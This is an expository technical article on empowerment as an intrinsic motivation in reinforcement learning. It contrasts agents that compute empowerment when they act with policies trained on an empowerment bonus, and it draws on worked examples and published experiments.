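# Agents that compute empowerment when they act and policies trained with an empowerment bonus

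## What empowerment is and two ways an agent can use it

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent will later perceive. An agent here is anything that senses an environment and acts on it, such as a robot, a video game character or an animal. Empowerment is zero when none of the agent's actions can affect what it will sense, and it grows with the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart.

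In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed empowerment as a utility function (a rule that scores situations as better or worse) that would not need to be redesigned for each new task. They drew on seemingly unrelated cases in which having more options is an advantage, whatever one later does with them. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets a person do more things, and a player of the board game Othello does well, other things being equal, to keep many moves available.

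Researchers have since used empowerment in two ways. Some agents compute it each time they act and move to where it is highest. Others were trained with a reward for reaching states of high empowerment, and may never compute it when they act. The two kinds of agent can behave the same way. Whether either kind wants control is a harder question, because the answer depends on what happens inside the agent and on what counts as a desire.

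### Some terms from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from the consequences of its actions. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It takes in an observation and outputs an action, or a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and its behavior depends on the network's parameters. A *reward* is a number that the designers assign to what happens at each step, such as one point for each block a robot arm puts in place. A *world model* predicts what would follow from an action the agent has not yet taken, so the agent can use it to compare courses of action before acting.

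*Policy-gradient training* is a common way to train a policy from rewards. The training program runs the policy many times, adds up the reward that followed each action, and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more probable in similar situations. It then repeats this with the updated policy. The procedure doesn't need a world model, though the resulting policy may contain one.

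### From mutual information to empowerment

The mathematics comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A sender puts a signal X into a channel, and a receiver gets a signal Y, which noise may have altered. The uncertainty about Y before it arrives is its entropy,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. The difference between them is the *mutual information*:

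$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

This is the average number of bits that one signal carries about the other. It depends on the sender's habits as well as on the line. A sender who always transmits the same thing conveys nothing, however good the connection. *Channel capacity* removes that dependence by taking the best case over all the ways in which the sender could distribute the signals:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

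Empowerment treats the agent as sender and receiver at once. Its actions are the signal sent, the environment is the channel, and its later sensor reading is the signal received. Let w be the present state of the world, Aⁿ a sequence of n actions that starts there, and Sₙ the sensor reading after the last of them. In the notation for a given state that Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use with slightly different letters, n-step empowerment is

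$$\mathfrak{E}_n(w) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_n \mid w).$$

The number n is the *horizon*. The distribution p(aⁿ) over action sequences, which the maximisation varies, is sometimes called the *probing distribution*. In this original form the sequences are "open-loop", meaning the agent fixes all n actions in advance and does not adjust them to what it senses along the way. The dependence on w matters to an agent that acts on the result, because a single figure for its general ability would give it no reason to go one way rather than another. The primer *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* therefore requires a version that distinguishes between states of the environment.

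Suppose an agent can flip a switch up or down and then looks at a lamp. If up always turns the lamp on and down always turns it off, the agent's one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If the lamp shows the wrong state at random one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the wire is cut, empowerment is zero, and adding more disconnected switches would not raise it.

Where there is no noise the formula simplifies a great deal. Each action sequence then leads to exactly one sensor reading, so nothing about the reading remains uncertain once the actions are known: H(Sₙ|Aⁿ) = 0, and the mutual information is simply H(Sₙ). Entropy is highest when all the possible readings are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange this by choosing suitable probabilities for its action sequences. With N reachable readings each has probability 1/N, and

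$$\mathfrak{E}_n(w) = \log_2 N.$$

In a deterministic world with finitely many states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so each additional bit doubles that number. In a noisy world, counting states is not enough, and empowerment is usually computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts with an even distribution over action sequences and repeatedly shifts weight towards those whose outcomes differ most from the average.

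### A grid with five actions

Klyubin and his co-authors calculated empowerment on a square grid. At each step, the agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and it senses which cell it is in. On an unbounded grid, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so 5 cells in one step and 13 in two.

Walls lower the count if an agent that moves against one stays where it is, as in the mazes that Salge and his co-authors describe. When the agent is in a corner, two of its four moves leave it in place. The same counting gives the other rows of this table.

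| Position | Cells within one step | One-step empowerment | Cells within two steps | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

The agent has five actions in every row, but the number of different places they lead to varies. In the corner, staying put and walking into either wall all leave the agent in the same place, so the measure treats these three actions as one result.

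Two-step empowerment in open space also shows the effect of the maximisation. The 25 action sequences are spread unevenly over 13 cells, with five leading back to the starting cell and only one leading to the cell two steps north. An agent that picked a sequence uniformly at random would end up in its starting cell more often than in any other cell, and the information between its actions and its final position would be about 3.54 bits. To get the full 3.70 bits, the probabilities have to make all 13 cells equally likely, for instance by choosing one sequence for each cell and giving every chosen sequence the same probability.

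### What an agent could do and what it does

An agent need not follow the probing distribution when it acts. If it always walks north across the open grid, its position is predictable, so its actual choices put no information into its sensors. Its empowerment at each cell is still 3.70 bits, because it could have gone elsewhere. To measure this potential, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest in *Keep Your Options Open* that we imagine the agent without its controller, so that only the body remains, and work out what that body could do.

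Salge and colleagues state outright that the policy of an agent that seeks empowerment differs from the distribution over actions used to calculate empowerment, though the two are easy to confuse. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), which considers robots that assist people, calls the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state". It adds that this distribution would be a poor guide to conduct because sending as much information as possible calls for randomised actions, which are generally of no use to someone pursuing a goal.

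*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to distinguish two kinds of empowerment. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there has many trails to choose from, so she has high *potential empowerment*, the quantity defined above. A hiker who takes one trail or another depending on what she has decided is using those options. Her *effective empowerment* is the amount of information her choices actually convey about her later position, and her potential empowerment is the maximum effective empowerment she could have from where she stands. Both agents compared here seek potential empowerment, so an agent described as "seeking control" can score very well by this measure while hardly ever exerting the control it has.

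### The choice of sensors and horizon

An agent's empowerment in a given place depends on what the agent senses and how far ahead the calculation looks. Klyubin and colleagues showed the effect of the sensors by adding a box to the open grid. With a horizon of five steps, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. If it can push the box but cannot sense where the box is, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box were not there. Adding a sensor for the box's position, with the physical world and the agent's abilities unchanged, raises empowerment near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, because two paths that end in the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the box is immovable, sensing it adds nothing, and empowerment near it is slightly lower than on open ground because the box blocks some paths.

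The same thing happens in a much larger system. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" in a closed arena with a ball. When they measured empowerment over everything in the scene, including joint angles and positions, the trained ant went to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When they measured it over the ball's position alone, the ant went to the ball. In a survival game, they measured it over the agent's inventory and left out health and hunger, because control over its exact health would include the ability to make it worse. The variables used to measure empowerment can differ from the policy's inputs, and in these experiments the policy could still observe the rest of the scene.

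The horizon matters in a similar way. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a three-by-three room has the same empowerment as one in an open field, since no wall stops its next move. In the ten-by-ten maze of the 2005 paper, two-step empowerment ranges from 1.58 to 3.70 bits. Ten-step empowerment ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and is highest in cells that are central to the maze as a whole. A horizon can also be too long. With a hundred steps the agent could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would have the same empowerment, log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which agents that know everything and can do everything find no structure in the world to guide them.

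More recent work often changes the formula. It replaces action sequences fixed in advance with "skills", which are policies that react to what happens on the way, and it replaces the fixed horizon with a random stopping time. The logic of the measure stays the same, but empowerment values from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Computing empowerment when acting, or rewarding it in training

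Suppose an agent is in the corner of the grid and the horizon is two steps. If it stays there, its empowerment stays at 2.58 bits. If it moves one cell along either wall, it will be able to reach 8 cells, which gives it 3 bits. An *empowerment planner* computes these values from its world model when it chooses an action, and it leaves the corner because 3 is more than 2.58. If the model is wrong, the planner will use the wrong values, so it maximises its own approximation of its empowerment.

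An *empowerment-trained policy* may take the same step for a different reason. During training, a separate procedure estimated the empowerment of each state the agent visited and paid out the estimate as reward, an *empowerment bonus*. Moves out of corners brought more of it than moves into them, and the updates made such moves more probable. Ji and colleagues, in the paper with the hiker, write the aim of such training as

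$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathfrak{E}(w_t)\Big],$$

where π is the policy and γ, a number below one, makes later empowerment count for less. The formula specifies which policy the training should find. It leaves open what that policy does internally when it meets a corner. It might estimate empowerment, or it might contain nothing more than an association between two adjacent walls and a move away from them.

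The bonus can be just one part of the training. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) add an empowerment estimate to the training of goal-reaching agents, so that they explore more where there are more futures to discover. The estimate is meant to help the agents learn their task.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

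This contrast is nearly as old as the concept. In their 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues observe that an agent can calculate its own empowerment, or someone else can calculate it from outside and use it as the fitness function of an evolutionary search. In the second case, they write, the agent "need not know anything about empowerment" and would merely behave as though it maximised empowerment.

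Salge and colleagues turned the observation into two hypotheses about living things. The weak version, their *behavioural empowerment hypothesis*, is that evolution has produced organisms which, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. This allows for organisms that use a suitable approximation. The strong version is that the agent actually computes empowerment. They do not propose the strong version for biology, and mention it mainly because it matters for artificial agents. They do not regard the evidence for any of their hypotheses as conclusive.

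The weak version of the hypothesis is only about behaviour. Its defenders would have to show that maximising empowerment produces behaviour like that of real organisms in comparable situations, and that they can predict what an organism will do from how it would affect the organism's empowerment. They would also expect the states that people call preferable to be, more often than not, states of high empowerment. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), children and adults were sensitive to how controllable things were when they intervened to learn about causes. This fits the weak hypothesis, but people could be sensitive to controllability without tracking a quantity as specific as channel capacity.

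To establish the strong version, one has to find the computation inside the agent, not just observe its behaviour. The agent must represent what its possible actions would lead to, turn this into a value for each state under consideration, and make a choice that depends on that value. Salge et al. remark that this is easy to check in artificial agents, whereas in biology one would have to explain how an organism could compute empowerment at all. The check is easy for a planner, because its programmers wrote the calculation into it. It is much less obviously easy for a trained neural network, because one can read every parameter and still not know what the network computes.

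Salge and his co-authors were writing about evolution, and applying their distinction to trained policies goes beyond what they claim. Still, the two cases are closely similar, because training, like evolution, selects behaviour from outside. A planner that computes empowerment satisfies the strong hypothesis by construction, if we overlook its approximations. An empowerment-trained policy may satisfy the weak one, but this has to be shown, because simpler habits can produce the same behaviour. In a bare room, a policy that has only learned to avoid obstacles will head for the open floor, just as an empowerment maximiser would. If a box that the agent can sense and push is added, the maximiser should move towards it, while the obstacle-avoiding policy should keep its distance.

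## Agents that compute empowerment each time they act

An empowerment planner repeats the same short calculation at every step. For each action open to it, it uses its world model to predict the state that would follow. It computes the empowerment of each predicted state, takes the action that leads to the highest value, observes where it has ended up, and starts again. In a world without noise the rule is

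$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathfrak{E}_n\big(f(w,a)\big),$$

where f(w, a) is the state that the model predicts after action a in state w. If an action can turn out in several ways, the planner weights the empowerment of each possible successor w′ by its probability:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \sum_{w'} p(w'\mid w,a)\,\mathfrak{E}_n(w').$$

Salge and colleagues describe this average as the most straightforward choice in a noisy world. When actions are continuous, like the acceleration of a motor, the planner can't try them all, so it tests a few and may miss the best one.

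An agent that maximises 15-step empowerment plans only one step ahead. For each state it could be in next, it computes how many outcomes it could bring about in a further 15 steps.

The rule is therefore greedy, and a planner that added up empowerment along a path would sometimes act differently. Suppose an agent can stay where its empowerment is 3 bits, or walk through a doorway where it is 2 bits into a hall where it is 6. The greedy planner always stays, because 3 is more than 2. Over five steps, staying adds up to 15 bits and leaving to 2 + 4 × 6 = 26, so a planner that maximised the sum would leave. Salge and colleagues warn that empowerment is not a "true value function", since an agent that climbs it step by step need not maximise any total over time. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) call the one-step choice the simplest way to get actions out of empowerment,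 and reinforcement learning with empowerment as the reward a more sophisticated one.

### The value of one successor

In a deterministic world the planner runs the action sequences through its model and counts the distinct results, as on the grid. In a noisy world it uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Number the action sequences 1 to N, and let p_v be the probability that the probing distribution currently gives to sequence v. The algorithm first measures how far the outcomes of each sequence differ from the average outcome:

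$$d_v = \sum_{s} p(s\mid w,a_v)\,\ln\frac{p(s\mid w,a_v)}{\sum_{i} p_i\, p(s\mid w,a_i)}.$$

It then gives more weight to the sequences that differ most:

$$p_v^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_v\, e^{d_v}}{\sum_i p_i\, e^{d_i}}.$$

After each update, the algorithm recomputes each d_v and takes the sum of p_v d_v as its current estimate of empowerment. It stops when the estimate hardly changes. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. Every sequence must start with a nonzero probability, because the updates multiply the probabilities and a zero would stay zero.

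For example, suppose a robot in front of a closed door can wait, which leaves the door shut, or push, which opens it half the time. The algorithm starts with a probability of 0.5 for each action, so the door is open a quarter of the time afterwards. This gives d = 0.288 for waiting and 0.144 for pushing. The first update changes the probabilities to 0.536 and 0.464, and later updates bring them towards 0.6 and 0.4. At those probabilities, both values of d are 0.223 nats, or 0.32 bits, which is the robot's empowerment. If pushing always opened the door, its empowerment would be 1 bit. The planner keeps only the empowerment value and discards the action probabilities.

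### The cost of looking ahead

With k actions and a horizon of n steps, there are kⁿ action sequences, and the planner has to examine them for every successor state. Over ten steps, five actions give almost 10 million sequences and twelve give about 62 billion.

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a remedy called "impoverished empowerment", which builds long sequences out of a few selected short ones. As Salge and colleagues describe it, the method examines all the short sequences, keeps those that contribute most to empowerment, and repeats this from the states where they end. If several sequences lead to the same state, it keeps one. A little noise improves the selection by favouring sequences whose end states lie far apart.

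An agent can also estimate empowerment by sampling action sequences. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, used a world of blocks modelled on the game Minecraft, in which an agent has twelve actions. For each successor state, their planner tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 steps and counted the places where they ended. If a fraction p of all sequences leads to some state, m random tries find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With 1,000 tries, the planner has a 63% chance of finding a state that one sequence in a thousand reaches, but only a 1% chance of finding a state that one in a hundred thousand reaches. Sampling thus underestimates empowerment most where a large area lies behind a narrow passage.

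Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, tried to correct this with a technique from game-playing programs. Tree search builds a tree of possible futures and explores further along the branches that have already led to new states. They first compared several versions with an exhaustive calculation in 1,000 random block worlds, at a horizon of four steps. When few predictions were allowed, the modified versions picked better actions than random sampling did. They then placed an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area, and allowed it at most 10,000 predicted steps per decision. The best version headed for the bridge in 52% of runs, compared with under 5% for plain tree search and 2% for random sampling. This version also counted the states that the agent would pass through on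 the way, so its score measures something somewhat different from empowerment.

For continuous movement, researchers often assume that the sensor reading depends on the action roughly linearly, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise on top. A standard matrix decomposition then splits the link between action and sensor into independent channels. If g_i is the strength of channel i relative to the noise, and the agent can spend a total power P on its actions, then

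$$\mathfrak{E} \approx \max_{P_i}\; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\,(1 + g_i P_i), \qquad \sum_i P_i \le P.$$

A procedure called "water-filling" finds the maximum. It gives power to the strongest channel first and starts on the next one once extra power would bring the same return in either. This is fast, but the linear assumption makes sudden changes in what the agent can do, such as when an object comes within reach, look gradual. The noise is necessary because a noiseless continuous channel could carry unlimited information, so every state would have infinite empowerment. Karl and colleagues also assume Gaussian noise, but they use neural networks to compute the mean and spread of the predicted outcome. They tested this only on a simulated pendulum whose dynamics they knew.

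### Mazes, pendulums and blocks

The first experiments mostly produced maps of empowerment rather than behaviour. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze, cells with high five-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all other cells, so a calculation that looked only five steps ahead reflected a property of the whole maze. Anthony and colleagues later found a similar relation in random networks and in a world with a pushable box, though in the box world it did not hold where the box was beyond the calculation's horizon.

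Balancing a pole is a standard test for control programs. In their introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues describe a simulated pendulum whose planner controlled only the acceleration of a motor. At each step, the planner tried five accelerations in its model and chose the one with the highest expected empowerment. The pendulum swung up and came to rest upright, although the planner had not been given that goal. This is probably because a small push near the top decides which way the pendulum falls, so even a weak motor can bring about very different futures. Jung, Polani and Stone had already obtained the same result in 2011 from starting positions that required several swings, and had applied the method to a simulated bicycle.

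However, the result depends on the settings. When the calculation assumed a stronger motor, the hanging position could also become a peak of empowerment, because the motor could reach every relevant position from there. The pendulum then stayed at the bottom instead of balancing. Other settings made it swing back and forth indefinitely.

In the block world, agents could move and also change their surroundings by picking up, placing or destroying blocks. Three agents with different bodies used the same planner, which counted only the positions an agent could reach. Each started on five layers of earth in a space three blocks wide, three deep and eight high. After 1,000 turns, the agent that could climb a single block had usually dug down and built rough staircases. The agent that could fly had cleared away blocks, because they only obstructed it. The agent that could neither climb nor fly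 usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got back out of a hole. The positions down the hole still counted towards its empowerment, even though it avoided them.

Salge and colleagues then added lava. An agent that touched it died and could no longer move, so it had only one reachable position and its empowerment was log₂ 1, or zero. The planner therefore avoided death without any penalty for dying. Where a stream of lava cut the agent off from a larger area, nearly every agent immediately fetched a block, laid it over the stream and crossed. The agents compared only states one step away, and each step of the bridge-building seems to have raised their empowerment a little, though to an observer they appeared to have the goal of reaching the other side. In another world the lava spread, and the agents built small islands, dug caves and roofed them over, or stopped the flow with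 a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials.

Random sampling was good enough to build a bridge here, but it almost never sent the agent across one in the later tree-search test. The number of steps predicted per decision probably explains much of the difference. Sampling a thousand 15-step sequences for each of twelve actions takes 180,000 predicted steps, 18 times the most that the later test allowed. That test also required one specific series of four moves.

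These experiments show what the decision rule can do with perfect information. The agents in the block world had a complete and exact model, including how lava flows. Salge and colleagues grant that a reinforcement learner with a large penalty for touching lava would presumably avoid it too. They are interested in the decision rule because it also produced stairs, bridges and caves without the separate rewards a designer would otherwise have had to devise.

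### A game companion

A planner can also maximise someone else's empowerment. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a computer-controlled companion for a simple dungeon game, in which a human player has to get past enemies to an exit. The companion chooses the action with the highest weighted sum

$$0.2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}_C] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}_T] + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}_P].$$

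The first term is the companion's expected empowerment and the last is the player's. The middle term, "transfer empowerment", measures how much the companion's actions could affect what the player senses, and is included to keep the companion close enough to help.

In test scenes, the companion shot an enemy that was about to shoot the player, even when the enemy was no threat to the companion itself. It followed the player through a narrow corridor that it would have avoided if it had acted only on its own empowerment. When enemies threatened both of them and the player would have been hurt but not killed, the companion saved itself first and then killed the player's attacker. When the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. Guckelsberger and his co-authors judged the behavior by watching the scenes and did not test whether people enjoy playing with such a companion.

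The first version of the companion had two faults. It protected the player only if it looked ahead more steps than the player had health points. Injured characters in this game act as well as healthy ones, so a companion that looked two steps ahead foresaw no loss of empowerment when a player with three health points was shot. The designers made injured characters' actions less reliable in the companion's calculation, so that each loss of health lowered empowerment. The companion also tended to flee from the player, because the player could shoot it. The designers removed from its predictions the player actions likely to kill it. Both fixes changed the companion's predictions but not the three empowerment terms or their weights.

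### A planner from 2026

The experiments above date from 2005 to 2018, but some researchers still build such planners. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend the greedy rule to several agents that affect one another. At every time step, their program linearizes the dynamics around the present state and computes each agent's empowerment by water-filling, treating the other agents' possible actions as noise. Each agent's best probing distribution depends on the others', so the program updates the distributions in turn until no agent could increase its empowerment by changing only its own. Each agent then takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment at the next step, assuming the others do nothing.

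With two pendulums joined by a tendon, this produced dominance when one agent was stronger and cooperation when the two were about equally strong. Instead of converging on a common heading as usual, a simulated flock of 125 agents split into two bands moving in opposite directions. In a variant that Shah and colleagues call altruistic, an agent chooses the action that maximises another agent's empowerment. The calculation is the same, except that the agent maximises the capacity of a different channel.

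### The model behind the choice

A planning agent chooses between actions using empowerment values computed from its model. Suppose a door is locked, but the model predicts that it will open when pushed. The agent counts the rooms beyond the door among its reachable states and goes to stand next to it. If the model never learns from the failed pushes, the agent will stay there, with high computed empowerment but low real empowerment. If the door is instead open but the model represents it as a wall, the agent walks past.

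A subtler error can occur in regions the agent has seldom visited, where its model may predict widely scattered outcomes. The calculation treats this uncertainty the same as real noise, so the computed empowerment is low and the agent keeps away. This is sensible if the noise is real, but if the model is merely untrained, the agent would do better in the long run to explore, as Salge and colleagues point out in the block-world paper. Empowerment gives it no reason to explore, because the measure ranks states by the control the agent expects to have and doesn't count improvements to the model's predictions.

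### Short horizons, local maxima and a panel of switches

Even with a perfect model, the planner ignores anything beyond its horizon, whether a cliff or a useful tool. In the world with spreading lava, the lava had little effect on the agents' choices until it was close enough to cut short many of the sampled sequences. A longer horizon would give earlier warning, but the computation required grows exponentially, and with a very long horizon every state may have the same empowerment.

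An agent that follows the greedy rule and can stand still will stop at the first state with higher empowerment than all its neighbours, even if a much better one is a few steps away. The pendulum avoided this because it cannot keep its speed and its position at once. It had to enter a new state even when every possible next state was worse, so it passed through stretches of low empowerment on its way to the top. Which other systems share this property was an open question when Salge and colleagues wrote their introduction. In the block world, random sampling helped by accident, because errors in the estimates sometimes made a worse neighbour look better and the agent left a spot where an exact calculation would have kept it.

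The last failure is inferred from the formula, and none of the experiments above tested it. Suppose a panel with eight switches stands on open ground. The switches are connected to nothing, but an agent next to the panel can flip one per step and sense their positions. With a horizon of eight steps, it can produce any of 2⁸ = 256 patterns, so its empowerment is at least 8 bits. On open ground without a panel in reach, it can get to 145 cells in eight steps, which gives 7.18 bits. Once the panel is within its horizon, the agent will tend to settle beside it and may never touch a switch.

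A screen that flickered at random would not have this effect, because the agent cannot control what appears on it. The agent has not tampered with its calculation. The eight bits are correct, and the panel offers more distinguishable outcomes than the open field. The formula alone cannot determine which outcomes matter. Designers could leave the switches out of the sensor reading, much as the block-world planner counted only positions, but they would then be making that decision for the agent. The formula draws the agent to the panel for the same reason it draws an agent to a box it can push, which Klyubin and colleagues presented as a sensible result.

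## Policies trained with an empowerment bonus

Training with an empowerment bonus works like other reinforcement learning, except that an empowerment estimator supplies some or all of the reward. In each iteration, the policy acts, the estimator scores the states the policy reached, and the training program updates the policy's parameters.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, built such a loop around the water-filling calculation that planners use for continuous movement. Their program cuts each recorded run into triples of a starting state, the next H actions, and the resulting state. A neural network learns from these triples to output, for any starting state, a matrix that turns the actions into a prediction of the final state. Water-filling on this matrix gives the state's empowerment. The program sums these values along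 the run, giving later ones less weight, and passes the sum to a standard learning algorithm as the reward. With no other reward, a policy learned to balance a simulated pendulum upright from camera images.

The empowerment estimator and the policy learn at the same time. The estimator learns only from states the policy has visited, and its estimates change as it improves. The reward for reaching the same state can therefore differ between early and late training.

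### The update with the bonus in it

The textbook form of the policy-gradient update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t (R_t - b_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t), \qquad R_t = \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\, r_k.$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, η is the size of the adjustment, and o_t and a_t are the observation and action at step t. R_t is the discounted reward that followed the action, and b_t is the reward that usually follows in that situation. Moving the parameters along the gradient makes a_t more probable. The parameters move in that direction if the action brought more reward than usual and in the opposite direction if it brought less.

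The bonus enters only through the reward:

$$r_t = \alpha\, r^{\text{task}}_t + \beta\, \hat{\mathfrak{E}}(w_{t+1}).$$

The hat marks an estimate, and the designers choose the weights α and β. With α = 0 the policy learns from empowerment alone.

Suppose an agent starts in the corner of the grid again, with empowerment computed over a horizon of two steps, and each run lasts one step. Its policy chooses with equal probability between staying, which leaves its empowerment at 2.58 bits, and moving out along a wall, which raises it to 3 bits. The average reward is 2.79, so moving out earns 0.21 more than average and staying earns 0.21 less. If the policy has one adjustable preference per action, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the preferences, and η is 1, an average update raises the probability of moving out from 50% to 55%. Further updates push it towards 100%.

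The empowerment values, 2.58 and 3, determine how far the update moves the parameters. The policy never receives them as input.

Many algorithms also train a *critic*, a second network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. The program then adjusts the policy, called the *actor*, towards actions for which the critic predicts high reward. If the reward is an empowerment estimate, the critic learns to predict future empowerment. The actor can run without the critic after training.

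### Mixing empowerment with a task

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, studied training for both kinds of reward together:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\alpha\, r^{\text{task}}_t + \beta\, \hat{\mathfrak{E}}(w_t)\big)\Big].$$

They expected empowerment to help mostly at the start, when a policy still earns little reward from the task. In a small grid world, they put the goal in the lower left, while the cells with the most reachable neighbours were in the upper right. With no weight on the task reward (α = 0), the upper right had the highest value. As they raised α and lowered β, the weight on empowerment, the peak moved to the goal.

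In simulated robot tasks, adding the empowerment bonus to a strong existing algorithm improved learning for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, but it did not help in some other tasks. Leibfried and colleagues did not find this surprising, because a task can give high rewards in states where the robot has little empowerment.

Garg and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a plain bonus can keep a policy from ever leaving a state of high empowerment because every step away reduces its reward. Their empowerment estimates along recorded runs show how easily this could happen. When a simulated ant has to get a ball to a goal, empowerment is high while the ball is at its feet and drops sharply when it kicks the ball away. When a robot gripper has to move a block, empowerment falls as it lifts the block, since the gripper has to stay closed to keep hold of it.

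Garg and colleagues therefore train a network to predict, for each state and action, the highest empowerment the agent reaches anywhere in the run, earlier or later. If a run passes through states with empowerment of 2, 5 and 1 bits, all three steps count as 5, so the policy loses no credit for leaving the best state. They add this prediction to the quantity the policy maximises and steadily reduce the prediction's weight to zero by the halfway point of training. The bonus improved learning on five combinations of task and dataset and made little difference on the rest. Because the policy receives no bonus in the second half of training, the bonus may affect its final behaviour mainly through the experience collected early on.

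### The variational bound

Training policies with an empowerment bonus outside small grids requires an estimator that works at that scale. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is infeasible for images because it goes through every action sequence and every outcome. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) instead estimates empowerment with neural networks trained on experience, using a lower bound that Barber and Agakov had derived earlier.

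Mutual information is symmetric. Instead of measuring how well the actions A predict the final state S′, one can measure how well the final state reveals the actions that led to it:

$$I(A;S'\mid w) = H(A\mid w) - H(A\mid S',w).$$

The first term is easy to compute because the program sets the probing distribution. The second requires p(a|s′,w), the true probability that the agent took action sequence a given that it started in w and ended in s′. This distribution is unknown in complex environments, so Mohamed and Rezende replaced it with a learned *decoder* q(a|s′,w), a network trained to infer the actions from the starting and final states.

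A standard inequality tells us which way the error goes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, is never negative. For every final state,

$$\sum_a p(a\mid s',w)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid s',w)}{q(a\mid s',w)} \;\ge\; 0.$$

So the average of log p is at least the average of log q. The average of log p is exactly −H(A|S′,w), and substituting gives

$$I(A;S'\mid w) \;\ge\; H(A\mid w) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(A\mid S',w)\big].$$

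The two sides differ by the average divergence between p and q, which is zero when the decoder is exactly right. The program can estimate the right-hand side from recorded starts, actions and outcomes alone, without a model of the environment.

For the robot in front of the door that opens half the time when pushed, the best probing distribution is 0.6 for waiting and 0.4 for pushing, so the uncertainty about the action is 0.97 bits. If the door is open, the robot pushed. If it is closed, the robot waited with probability 0.75. A decoder that has learned these probabilities gives the correct estimate of 0.32 bits. A decoder that has learned what an open door means but still gives even odds for a closed one yields an estimate of only 0.17 bits, even though the robot has the same control.

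Training alternates between improving the decoder and shifting the probing distribution towards sequences that the decoder can identify. Another network learns to output the resulting value directly, so the program does not have to repeat the search for every state. In rooms with at most 400 states, the system used small images and a horizon of five steps, and its empowerment maps closely matched the exact ones. But the bound can be looser in some states than in others, so a policy rewarded with it might lead the agent to a state where the decoder is more accurate instead of one where the agent has more control.

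Ji and colleagues used Mohamed and Rezende's method as a baseline in *Scaling Empowered Agents* and found its training unstable. Their version also failed to identify the upright pendulum as a state of high empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende had not published their code, so Ji and colleagues had to write their own, and part of the failure may be due to the reimplementation.

Much training with empowerment rewards derives from Mohamed and Rezende's work, but their own agent is not an empowerment-trained policy. It follows a separate policy planned from the empowerment values. In their experiments, this policy was the greedy one-step rule. In a maze filling with lava, the agent computed the expected empowerment after each of nine possible actions, took the action with the highest value, and walled itself off in a corridor. Mohamed and Rezende mention that the values could instead be used as a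 reward for an ordinary learning algorithm, as most of the later work did.

### Why learning skills is not the same as seeking empowerment

Much of the recent progress comes from a related field, which trains a single network to carry out many different *skills*. The network receives a vector z along with its observation and behaves differently for each z. A classifier predicts z from where the agent ends up, and the network receives reward when the prediction is correct. This trains the network to make the skills' results easy to tell apart.

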